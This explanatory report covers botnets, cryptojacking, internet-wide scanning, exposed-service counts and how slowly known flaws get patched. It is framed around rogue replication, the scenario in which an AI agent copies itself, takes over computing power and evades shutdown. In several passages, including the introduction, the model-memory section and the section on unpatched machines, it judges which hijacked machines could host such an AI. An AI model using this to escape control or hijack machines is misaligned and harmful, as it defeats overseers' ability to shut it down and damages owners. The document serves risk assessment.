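# Unsecured and idle computers taken over by botnets and cryptocurrency miners, and what they could offer a self-replicating AI

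## Background: hijacked machines and what can be taken from them

A hijacked computer is one that an outsider controls over the internet without the owner's permission, and usually without their knowledge. It may be a home router, a security camera, a company server or a data-centre machine rented by the hour. Hijackings go back to the 1980s, and since 2016 the targets have widened from office PCs to cameras, routers, cloud machines and, lately, the clusters that run AI models. Hijackers mostly want to flood websites with traffic, disguise where other crimes come from, or mine cryptocurrency. Mining means computing enormous numbers of guesses in return for coins from a digital currency's network. Mining on someone else's machine without permission is usually called cryptojacking.

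People who study AI risk are interested in these machines because a program that copies itself needs somewhere to run. They worry about what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that its copies keep running after the original task has ended.

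### How an outsider gets in

Every machine on the internet communicates through an IP address, a number the network uses to route data to it. In a household, the router usually has one public address, which the laptops and cameras behind it share. An outsider can open a connection to one of those cameras only if the router forwards the connection, which many routers do so that owners can check the camera from work.

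To connect to a machine, a visitor needs its address and a program on the machine that answers. A program that waits for incoming connections, such as a web server, a database or a router's settings page, is called a service. One machine can run many services, each on its own numbered port, much as one street address can have many flats. A service is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it.

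Most services then require a login, either a password or a cryptographic key. Some owners never set a password or left the factory one in place. Other passwords are weak enough to guess or have already been stolen. Some services also have a programming flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the machine by sending it a message, without logging in.

TheMoon is malware that has infected routers since at least 2014. According to the FBI's May 2025 alert *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers*, it looks for open ports and sends a command to a vulnerable script on the router, without needing a password. Once installed, it contacts a command server, through which the operator can instruct it to look for more vulnerable routers.

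A worm is software that copies itself from one machine to the next without a person's help. According to IEEE's *Worm*, a virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file and travel with it. The best-known early worm is the Morris worm of 1988, which infected an estimated 6,000 systems. It led directly to the founding of the first computer emergency team, at Carnegie Mellon University, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*.

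A botnet is a set of hijacked machines that act on one operator's instructions. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST. An operator can assemble a botnet with a worm or from a single server that tries one address after another. Either way, according to IEEE's *Botnet*, each infected device keeps working normally as far as its owner can tell. The owner of a hijacked security camera, for example, has no reason to inspect it while it still shows the driveway.

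The classic use of a botnet is the denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic or requests until ordinary visitors cannot get through. When the traffic comes from many machines at once, it is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. According to *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the distributed form is worse because many machines can send far more traffic than one and the target has no single address to block. Some of these attacks rely on volume, while others exploit weak points in network protocols or send requests that take a lot of processing to answer. Attackers often combine these methods.

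### Spare capacity, unattended machines and stolen accounts

Machines are vulnerable to hijacking for different reasons, and the reason affects how much a hijacker gets and how soon anyone notices.

The most common resource is spare capacity on a machine in use. An office computer used for email all day needs only a small part of its processor, and almost none at night. Servers have spare capacity too. Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues (2025), in *Coach*, tracked more than a million virtual machines (slices of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer) in Microsoft's Azure cloud for two weeks in May 2024. Most of those that lasted longer than a day used less than 50% of their processor capacity on average. These averages overstate actual use, because the researchers recorded the peak of every five-minute interval.

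Cast AI reports much more idle capacity, with average processor use of 8% in 2025, down from 10% the year before, and 5% for graphics processors. It measured tens of thousands of Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of cloud machines managed by one program. Cast AI sells software that reduces this waste, and it took its measurements at organisations that later turned that software on, so the sample is probably more wasteful than average. But even if the real average for ordinary processors were three times as high, about three quarters of their capacity would be idle at a typical moment.

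A hijacker cannot take all of a machine's idle capacity without disturbing its owner. Reidys and colleagues found that a virtual machine's processor use often swings by as much as 60 percentage points over its lifetime, so a program that uses all the spare capacity at quiet times will interfere with the owner's work when demand rises.

People have put idle machines to work in this way, with permission, for over forty years. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto for more than 100 office computers that mostly sat unused at night. A running copy queried one machine after another until an idle one replied, then sent it a request to restart over the network and load the same program. If one copy failed, the rest found a replacement. The worm had no way to seize a machine that was running something else, and the programs never touched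 a user's disk, because the scheme depended on users' trust.

Shoch and Hupp once left a small worm running overnight and came back to find that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and crashed every computer it reached, while the surviving copies kept looking for new ones. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp used a built-in emergency signal to stop every copy at once, and were left with 100 crashed machines around the building. Later worms worked properly, and one ran for over a month.

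A common example of an unattended machine is a router that a family bought fifteen years ago and has not thought about since. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security updates for old models, and the FBI warns that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive them. If someone finds a flaw after the updates stop, it stays open until the owner throws the router away.

Companies also forget about machines they own. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) looked for "comatose" servers, meaning those that had shown no sign of activity for six months or more. In data from 2014 and 2015, covering about a dozen facilities, roughly a quarter of physical servers and about 30% of virtual machines were comatose at companies that had done nothing about the problem. The data are old and the sample is small, and Koomey and Taylor advise against reading the figures too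 precisely. At the facilities that had seen their own 2014 figures, the comatose share fell from 34% to 8% within a year, so the servers had apparently been left running because nobody knew about them. Koomey and Taylor add that such servers are unlikely to have the latest security patches. They did not measure this, but people are unlikely to keep updating machines they have forgotten.

A thief with a stolen cloud account can start new machines instead of looking for existing ones to take over. Cloud companies let customers start as many machines as their account's quota allows and pay later, so anyone with a customer's login can do the same at the customer's expense. Reidys and colleagues note that cloud companies also keep some capacity unsold so that customers can expand at short notice, and a thief with a stolen login can use that capacity too. A typical victim is a student who signs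 up for a cloud course and picks a weak password. Microsoft has observed large campaigns against student and pay-as-you-go accounts, in which the intruders started short-lived virtual machines.

Large organisations are victims too. In autumn 2024 the US Agency for International Development learned that someone had guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment, used it to create a second account and begun mining. FedScoop put the resulting cloud charges at around half a million dollars. In a campaign against Amazon's cloud customers that began in November 2025, the miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder's first access, according to Amazon's account in The Hacker News (2025). The hijacking ends when the quota runs out or somebody notices, perhaps from the bill.

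### Bandwidth, address, data and computation

People who learn that their computer has been part of a botnet are often puzzled, because they don't use it for banking or keep anything secret on it. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Scrap Value of a Hacked PC, Revisited* (2012) charted the criminal uses of a hacked computer for these readers. A later catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), from a US non-profit that classifies attack techniques, lists mining cryptocurrency, selling bandwidth to proxy networks, and sending text messages and spam. These uses depend on four things that a hijacker can take from a machine.

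Denial-of-service attacks consume bandwidth, the capacity to send and receive data. In 2016, hacked routers, cameras and video recorders in the Mirai botnet knocked the KrebsOnSecurity website offline for nearly four days. A study reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2018) estimated that the attack cost the devices' owners about $324,000 in extra electricity and bandwidth, though few owners would notice their share.

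A hijacked machine's network address has value apart from its bandwidth. A proxy passes on other people's traffic, so a website registers the proxy's address instead of the real one. If the proxy is a hijacked home router in Ohio, a thief on another continent appears to be connecting from a household there. Logging in to a shop with a stolen password takes hardly any bandwidth, so a thief who is paying for an innocent-looking address can use a slow old router as well as a new one. The bandwidth entry in MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) treats the address and the bandwidth together, since hijackers sell both to proxy services.

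Stored data means files, passwords and keys. The intruders whom Microsoft (2026) tracks as Storm-2949 copied files from their victims' cloud storage and focused on documents about remote access to the victims' networks, presumably to get further into those networks. A hijacker can keep copied data after leaving a machine, but can use its bandwidth, address and computation only while still on it.

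The most common way to make money from stolen processor time is to mine cryptocurrency. The compute entry in MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) says that servers and cloud systems are frequent targets because they are likely to have more resources to take. It also says that some mining software finds and shuts down rival miners on the same machine. Proxies can often share a router, but two miners can't both use the whole processor. A miner only runs calculations, and the entry says this kind of theft is hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary system features.

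Cloud mining also depends on theft to be profitable. Microsoft guidance that uses mining rates from February 2023 says that mining on cloud machines is not financially viable for anyone who pays for them. In attacks that Microsoft observed, victims were charged more than $300,000 in fees. The mined coins were presumably worth less than the fees, which the thieves did not have to pay.

### Processors, GPUs and what an AI model needs

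The usefulness of stolen computing power depends on the chip. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to work through long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI models, because running them mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers.

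The GPUs that suit AI also suit some kinds of mining. By Microsoft's figures for a variant of Ethereum, Nvidia's T4, a small data-centre GPU, makes 25 million guesses per second, and the larger A100 makes 175 million. Microsoft rates GPUs as far more effective than any CPU on offer. But the developers of Monero, a currency popular with cryptojackers, chose a mining algorithm that runs best on ordinary CPUs, so a large mining botnet may contain very little hardware that is useful for AI.

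AI work takes two forms, training and inference, which have different needs. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, using a huge body of data. For a large model, this takes many GPUs over weeks or months, and the GPUs must constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them slow the whole process. Inference is running a trained model to get answers. The parameters stay fixed, and one machine can serve a request on its own if it has enough memory for the model.

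The memory a model needs is easy to estimate from its number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single 40-gigabyte A100. A model with 400 billion takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fill twenty of those cards and leave no memory for running it. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces both figures but makes the model somewhat worse.

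A self-copying AI would at least need to run inference, and it would have to carry much more data than an ordinary worm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a full replica of an AI agent as its parameters, its application code and the software environment in which they run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models would also have to smuggle out or recreate their own parameters, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

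## How exposed machines are found and counted

Criminals who want to take over exposed machines and researchers who want to count them both use internet-wide scans. A program sends a short message to every public IP address, or to a large sample of them, and records which ones reply.

### Scanning every address

Until 2013, scanning every internet address in the older format, IPv4, took weeks or a great many machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) then described a free scanner that could do it in under 45 minutes from one mid-range machine on an ordinary office connection. IPv4 addresses are 32-bit numbers, so about 4.3 billion are possible, of which about 3.7 billion are allocated, according to Shukla (2013). At ZMap's rate of 1.4 million probes per second, probing the allocated addresses takes about 2,640 seconds, or 44 minutes.

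ZMap visits the addresses in random order, because going through them in sequence would hit one organisation's network with thousands of probes at once. A shuffled list of four billion addresses would use a lot of memory, so ZMap generates the order by multiplication. For example, one can start at 1, repeatedly multiply by 3, and each time keep only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 7. The results are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which is every number from 1 to 6 in scrambled order. ZMap does the same with 4,294,967,311, the first prime above 2^32, and picks a new multiplier and starting point for each scan.

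Each probe is a request to open a connection on one port. A machine with a service on that port accepts, one without may send back a refusal, and most addresses never reply. ZMap puts a number in each probe, calculated from the address and a secret key. A genuine reply contains the matching number, so ZMap can recognize replies without keeping a record of the probes it has sent. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that one probe per address finds about 98% of the machines listening at that moment. Slower scans found no more machines, though the time of day changed the result by about 3% either way.

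Firewalls and similar equipment sometimes accept connections for addresses where nothing is running, so an accepted connection doesn't prove that a service is there. To check, a second program completes the connection, exchanges the first few messages that the expected kind of service would use, and records the reply, which often includes the software's name and version.

Services also run on unexpected ports. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 3% of web services run on port 80, the standard one. Each address has 65,536 ports, and the 44-minute scan covers only one of them. At the same speed, one machine would need about five and a half years to try every port at every address.

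The newer address format, IPv6, uses 128-bit numbers. A full scan at ZMap's speed would take nearly eight trillion trillion years, so scanners work from lists of addresses learned in other ways, such as by looking up the names of known websites. A machine that has only an IPv6 address and is not on any list is practically impossible to find. But most services with an IPv6 address can also be reached over IPv4, as Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) note in *Censys*, so few of them are probably hidden from scanners so far.

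### The Carna botnet

A botnet carried out one of the largest counts of the period. In March 2013 an anonymous author announced it on the security mailing list Full Disclosure (2013) and published a report, *Internet Census 2012*. The author had taken over about 420,000 devices, mostly home routers and set-top boxes with no password or a factory-set one, and used them to scan all of IPv4 between March and December 2012. Help Net Security's *Researcher ropes poorly protected devices into botnet to map the Internet* called the experiment fascinating but technically illegal.

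The author first tried about 100,000 random addresses and estimated that at least 100,000 devices worldwide were open, or about one in every 36,000 addresses. A device that tries ten addresses per second should therefore find another within an hour. If every new device joins the search, the number of devices doubles each hour and reaches 100,000 after about 16.5 hours. This calculation is too optimistic towards the end, when most open devices have joined and the rest are harder to find. Even so, the first full scan took only about a night.

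The botnet had to keep rescanning the internet to find devices it had lost. The author had chosen not to install the program permanently, so it disappeared whenever a device restarted, which many did every few days. Home connections also changed address. About 9,000 of the botnet's devices handled the rescanning and collected results. Around 85% of the botnet was reachable at any one time.

A criminal botnet called Aidra was spreading through the same kinds of device as Carna, so Carna's operator closed the login route on each device after taking it over. Within a day, Carna had about 100,000 devices, and its operator estimated that Aidra had a little more than half as many. Carna later picked up machines that Aidra had lost.

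The 420,000 devices were about a quarter of the open ones that the author found. Many of the others were too small or limited to run the program, which took up at most 60 kilobytes. An AI model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, more than 250,000 times as much.

The report's estimate of the size of the internet depends on which addresses are counted. About 450 million were definitely in use and reachable. Adding firewalled addresses and those that only had a name registered brings the total to 1.3 billion.

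### Search engines, decoys and unused addresses

People can get internet scan results without running a scan themselves. Shodan, launched in 2009, and Censys, which began as a University of Michigan project in 2015, scan continuously and let users search the results. Shadowserver, a non-profit, scans all of IPv4 every day and sends network owners reports about their own machines. Its *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* (2021), for example, lists Microsoft email servers with known serious flaws.

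Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys, write that attackers have also used Shodan and Censys to find targets. Some got access through Censys's free programme for researchers. Censys now gives applicants it is unsure about delayed or partial data, which may leave out records on software flaws and industrial systems.

A scan shows which machines are exposed, but not who is trying to break into them. To find that out, researchers set up honeypots, decoy machines that attract intruders and record what they do.

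*Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds* describes a test run in July and August 2021 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security. Unit 42 placed 320 decoys in cloud data centres across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, 80 for each of four common services, and gave them a few accounts with weak passwords. A decoy counted as compromised when an intruder logged in to one of these accounts, and the system then reset the decoy.

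The remote-login decoys lasted about three hours on average before the first break-in, the databases eight and a half hours, the remote desktops 11 hours and the file-sharing servers 41 hours. Intruders got into 80% of the decoys within a day and all of them within a week. Unit 42 writes that attackers need only a few minutes, which was true of some decoys but is far below these averages. The fastest intruder got into 96% of the 80 databases within 30 seconds.

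Intruders broke into each remote-login decoy an average of 26 times a day. Real machines may be broken into less often, because the decoys were reset after every break-in, while a real intruder may close the way in, as Carna's author did. Unit 42 also blocked the addresses of known scanners on 48 of the decoys, but this had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Most attackers' addresses appeared on only one day, so the block list was always out of date.

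Rarer services attract much less attention. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports on a decoy that offered services for exchanging medical records and images from November 2024 to August 2025. There was no sign that anyone was scanning the whole internet for such services. But the decoy did not imitate a real hospital, so a more selective attacker could have skipped it.

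A single decoy also attracts only some of the people looking for exposed machines. *OllamaDrama* (2026) used four decoys posing as exposed AI model servers. Of the addresses that visited, 65% contacted only one decoy and 8% contacted all four.

Attackers may take over a new machine before the search engines find and count it. In September 2024, Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoys on Google's cloud. Censys took about 12 hours on average to find them, and Shodan about 76. Attackers took three hours in Unit 42's test, but the comparison is rough because the tests were three years apart and used different decoys.

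A network telescope is a block of public addresses with no machines behind them. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic that arrives is a scan, a mistake or a side effect of an attack. Mok and claffy note in *Internet Voyager for Gathering Cyber Threat Intelligence* that researchers use telescopes to identify the victims of denial-of-service attacks. This works because attackers often forge the return addresses on their traffic, so the victim's replies go to the forged addresses, some of which belong to the telescope.

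Telescopes can also detect worms. If a hijacked machine tried ten random addresses per second, as Carna did, a telescope covering one 256th of all addresses would receive a probe from it about every 26 seconds. But a telescope never replies, so it can't show what the machine would have done next.

Durumeric and colleagues used a network telescope called ORION and found that the scanning tool ZMap sent about 35% of the most common type of scan traffic in early 2024. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, and none of the 100 networks that sent the most belonged to a university. Some criminals have also adopted ZMap, and between 2021 and 2023 it was built into variants of two device botnets, Mirai and Medusa.

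### Why the counts mislead

A scan counts addresses, or services at addresses, not machines. A home router that gets a new address every day will look like seven routers in a week's data. Scans also undercount, because they usually miss devices that share a household's address.

Search engines for exposed machines also list services that have since disappeared. Durumeric and colleagues picked 10,000 random addresses, looked up what five engines listed there, and checked which of the services still answered. They then estimated how many live services each engine listed in total, excluding duplicates.

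| Search engine | Services listed | Estimated live services |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 270 million |

Censys staff ran this test and Censys came out on top, so the exact ranking is somewhat suspect, but the differences are very large. ZoomEye listed the most services, but only about a tenth of them were still there.

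Scans can also mislabel devices. Shodan listed 216,000 devices as running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 were confirmed to run it. Shodan applied the label when a service on a certain port replied with the words "operating" and "system", which hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services do. A few machines also inflate counts of services by sending nearly identical replies on many ports. They are a negligible share of all machines, but in a scan of every port their fake services outnumber the real ones.

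Honeypots inflate the counts as well. A scanner that found all 320 of Unit 42's decoys would have recorded them as exposed servers, and a criminal who broke into them might have counted them as victims.

Even a small correction of this kind can change a trend. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that Censys had counted about 138,000 exposed machines running industrial control systems, up from 129,000 in 2024. In August Censys (2026) removed some that were probably not real industrial devices, which left 134,000. This lowered the total by only 3%, but it cut the growth since 2024 from about 7% to 4%.

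An exposed machine may still be safe from takeover by an outsider. A public website has to be exposed to be useful, and a login page with a strong password may be safe. Shadowserver's *Device Identification Report* (2021) counts devices by make and model without assessing whether they are vulnerable. When Shadowserver lists an email server as vulnerable, it mostly relies on the software version it observed. This can be misleading, for example if the owner has switched off the vulnerable feature.

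### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Most of the 794 million services in Censys's 2025 count are probably websites and other things their owners meant to make public. Counts of particular kinds of software are much smaller. In April 2026 Censys found about 5.9 million machines offering FTP, an old way of transferring files, down from 10.1 million in 2024, according to VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026).

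AI software is found at relatively few internet addresses, but the number is growing fast. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that Censys found it at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. Censys's preview of the same research put the July figure about 10% higher, at over 294,000, but showed nearly the same growth rate, so the trend is more reliable than the total.

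Few of these addresses may have powerful AI hardware behind them. The largest group, 113,926 machines, runs n8n, a program that automates tasks by connecting other services, including AI agents, and doesn't need a GPU. It stores passwords and keys for the services it connects, so an intruder would probably gain more from those than from the processor. Of the n8n servers that report a version, 76% run one with at least one critical flaw.

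A new program can become widely exposed within weeks. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, got its first control panel on January 5, 2026. According to Pogorelec, Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. An exposed panel may still require a password, so the count may include agents that a stranger could not control.

Some of the exposed AI programs are designed to break into computers. In *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (November 2026), Shadowserver announced daily scans for 15 tools that AI models can use to find and attack vulnerable machines with little human help.

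Finding a machine does not always reveal who owns it. About 70% of the exposed industrial systems are on consumer and mobile networks, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Many are at unstaffed sites such as pump houses and connect through a cellular modem. The registration records for their addresses often name the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment and may not know whose it is. Researchers may therefore be unable to warn the owner, but an intruder can connect without knowing who that is. In July 2026 CISA warned that intruders were changing passwords on exposed controllers at water systems and locking operators out. Some affected utilities had to tell residents to boil their water.

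## How slowly known flaws are closed, and what speeds it up

When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker usually publishes a patch, a corrected version of the program. The patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it. Repeated internet-wide scans show how many machines are still open to a known flaw. The number tends to fall quickly for a week or two and then very slowly, a decline called patch decay.

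### A model with a floor

A short formula describes the typical shape:

N(t) = F + (N0 − F)e^(−kt)

N0 is the number of open machines at the start, and N(t) is the number still open after t days. F is the floor, the number of machines that nobody will ever fix. The number of other open machines, initially N0 − F, falls by the same fraction every day. The constant k sets that fraction, and the number halves every 0.693/k days.

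Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind a large share of secure websites, and it became public on April 7, 2014. It let a stranger read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which might include passwords or encryption keys. It did not let anyone run commands, so it was not a direct way to hijack a machine, but researchers measured its repair unusually well. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned all of IPv4 for vulnerable web servers on four consecutive days.

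| Day in April 2014 | Vulnerable servers | Fall since the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 | 1,762,470 | |
| Friday 11 | 1,598,619 | 163,851 |
| Saturday 12 | 1,501,848 | 96,771 |
| Sunday 13 | 1,465,879 | 35,969 |

In the model, each day's fall is a fixed fraction of the previous day's. Saturday's fall was 59% of Friday's, which gives a k of about 0.53 per day, so the number of fixable servers would halve every 1.3 days. If every later fall were also 59% of the one before, the falls would total about 400,000 servers, leaving a floor of 1.36 million. The formula predicts 1.44 million vulnerable servers for Sunday, within 2% of the real count.

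The floor was far too high, though. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reports a full scan that found only 588,686 vulnerable machines by April 24. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of cases, far too few to explain the gap. Part of the error arose because patching slowed over a weekend and the formula treated that as the end of patching. The formula also assumes that owners act independently, and they didn't. Ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, held 57% of the vulnerable servers. When a few of those companies patched their machines on April 22 and 23, the vulnerable share of all secure web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

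So the formula is good for describing a curve afterwards and poor at predicting the floor from the first few days.

### Heartbleed over two months

The most popular websites patched quickly. Only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and none were after 48 hours. Among the million most popular sites, 11.5% of those offering secure connections were vulnerable on April 9 and 3.1% on June 4. Across all of IPv4, the share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same period. Nearly all of the improvement came before the end of April.

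The machines left unfixed differed from those that owners fixed early. Durumeric and colleagues found that 56% of the machines still vulnerable on April 24 were embedded devices, meaning equipment with a small computer inside, including printers, firewalls, security cameras, network storage boxes and a till system for pizza restaurants. Many of these had no patch that an administrator could install at the time.

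### Conficker over six years

The Windows worm Conficker, first detected in November 2008, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, about a third of all Windows machines still lacked the patch. Later versions of the worm also spread through USB sticks and weakly protected shared folders.

Infected machines checked a new list of website names for instructions every day. In early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those names before the attackers could use them. The attackers lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it, but the machines kept contacting those names, and the group's servers recorded each connection. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses nearly six years of these records from 62 countries. Because home connections change address, it counts addresses per hour instead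 of per week. This undercounts the machines but makes countries comparable.

The worm kept spreading without its creators until around the end of 2010, when it ran out of new machines to infect. After that, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, a rate that halves the number in about a year and a half. The yearly decline ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study came out.

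Asghari and colleagues fitted these curves without assuming a floor, a level at which infections stop falling, and the fit was good in every country. If a million infections kept falling by 37% a year, about 4,000 would remain after twelve years. Asghari was less hopeful about the people who were still infected. "They might remain infected forever," he said, according to Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed*. Six years of data isn't enough to tell whether infections would keep falling or level off. In practice, a group that takes 18 months to halve is close enough to a floor, because new flaws appear much faster than that.

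In many countries, the Conficker worm declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it infected. People with infected computers apparently replaced them later than average. Conficker also switched off Windows updates and blocked security websites, so the usual automatic repairs could not reach many of these machines.

### Two recent cases

*Aftershock* (2026) measures how long fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the Android operating system, take to reach the versions that phone makers build on. Its main sample has 201 cases, each one flaw in one release line. After 30 days 39.3% were still open, and after 60 days 25.4%. The formula then gives a half-life of 14 days and a floor of 21%. This floor is again too high, because all 201 cases were fixed within 95 days, but the sample includes only flaws that did get a fix. In a separate count that starts from public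 disclosure, 82 of 188 cases were still open, half of them for at least 86 days and one for 640.

The next step, from the release line to a customer's phone, was even slower. *Aftershock* follows only eight cases that far. All eight took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180. During that time, even owners who install every update on the day it arrives are still exposed to the flaw.

React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software that became public on December 3, 2025, is the best recent example of how quickly owners patch machines that anyone on the internet can reach. It lets a stranger run commands on a server with a single request and no login, and some intruders used it to install cryptocurrency miners. Five days after the flaw became public, more than 77,000 addresses were still unpatched, according to ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000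 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025). Particle News reported that by mid-December the security company Wiz estimated that about half of the exposed systems it knew of were still vulnerable, which suggests a half-life of roughly ten days. The same report put Shadowserver's count at about 137,200 vulnerable addresses. That count and the earlier 77,000 presumably came from different tests, because the number of vulnerable servers probably did not nearly double while owners were patching.

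### Why some machines are never fixed

Some devices can't be patched because the maker has closed, has stopped supporting the model, or never built a way to update it. Occasionally a maker doesn't accept that there is anything to fix, as happened with Ray, a program for running AI clusters.

For other machines, a patch exists but the owner doesn't know the machine needs it. This happens to professionals too. Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to operators of machines that were still vulnerable, and 17 answered a short survey. All 17 already knew about the flaw and had patched other machines. Their most common explanations were that they had missed these machines or did not control them directly. The problem is worse for households, because few people think of a camera or a storage box as a computer. When an internet provider told customers that such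 a device was infected, many responded by running antivirus software on their PC.

Owners also have little reason to act, since most of the harm falls on other people, such as those whose websites a hijacked camera helps to flood with traffic. Internet providers have little reason to act either, because they would have to pay staff to handle calls from annoyed customers, and most of the benefit would go to people on other networks.

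For an AI program trying to survive on hijacked machines, the machines that stay unpatched for years matter more than those fixed soon after a flaw is announced. A new flaw leaves many servers open for a few weeks, but owners of valuable servers are among the first to fix them. The machines that stay open for years are often like the printers and cameras in the Heartbleed scans, which have far too little memory for a large AI model. Forgotten company servers are the main exception.

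### Letters, quarantine and automatic updates

Telling operators that their machines are vulnerable can speed up patching, and it takes little effort. Durumeric and colleagues tested this on the operators of about 150,000 machines, excluding embedded devices, that were still vulnerable to Heartbleed. They randomly split the operators into two groups, notified one on April 28 and the other on May 7, and scanned the machines every eight hours. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the group not yet notified.

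The letters therefore raised patching by nearly half, or about 13 percentage points. This measure is generous because an operator with hundreds of open machines counted as having begun after fixing one. Both groups levelled off at around 57%, but the long-run effect is unknown because the second group got its letters before the first had finished. More than three quarters of the operators never replied, but most of those had fixed something within three weeks.

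Heartbleed was widely covered in the news, which may have helped. *Didn't You Hear Me?*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, reports that in early studies, notifications generally helped a significant fraction of operators, but the vast majority of systems stayed unpatched.

Internet providers can cut off infected customers as well as write to them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a European provider that had several million customers, including some with devices infected by the Mirai malware, which spread through factory-set passwords. The provider quarantined some of the infected customers, redirecting them to a notice about the infection whenever they tried to open a web page outside a list of 41 approved sites. The list included online banking, webmail and a forum for elderly people. Customers could end the quarantine themselves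 by filling in a form saying what they had done about the infection.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to be quarantined, to get only an email, or to hear nothing for 14 days. They also tracked infected customers on two of the provider's other networks, where nobody received a warning.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
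| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked, mainly by getting devices cleaned sooner. Email made no measurable difference. Because the groups are small, the true gap between quarantine and no notice could be much smaller or larger than the 18 points measured.

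Surprisingly many devices became clean without their owners receiving any warning. Like Carna's program, Mirai disappears when the device restarts, so anyone who unplugs a camera removes it by accident. Businesses leave equipment running, which may be why theirs stayed infected longer. But a restart doesn't change the password, and in the laboratory Çetin and colleagues saw restarted devices become reinfected with Mirai within minutes. In real homes, however, only 5 of 97 quarantined customers had another infection in the following five months. The researchers looked for a satisfactory explanation for this difference but did not find one.

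Quarantine is hard to expand for two reasons. The provider relied on daily infection reports from Shadowserver, which on a typical day included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that a network telescope detected. Providers also have to pay for the work themselves.

Governments have tried to organise this kind of clean-up nationally. By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programmes that collected infection data, passed it to internet providers and helped customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues compared these countries and Finland, which had an older scheme, with the rest of their sample. They found no visible effect on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. Providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators no longer controlled it. If so, that was a mistake, because a machine left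 open to one intruder was apparently easy for another to enter. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet of the time, also appeared in the Conficker records, although a stricter day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%.

Automatic updates are probably the most powerful remedy, since they don't require the owner to notice or decide anything, but the evidence for this is indirect. Asghari and colleagues found that countries with high rates of software piracy had Conficker peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, after allowing for general technical development and for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. People with pirated copies often switched off updates for fear that an update would disable their software. Piracy may go along with other risky habits, so the whole difference can't be attributed to updates. The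 Heartbleed figures also support automatic updates, since a few hosting companies fixed more machines in a day than thousands of separate owners would have.

### Product-security laws

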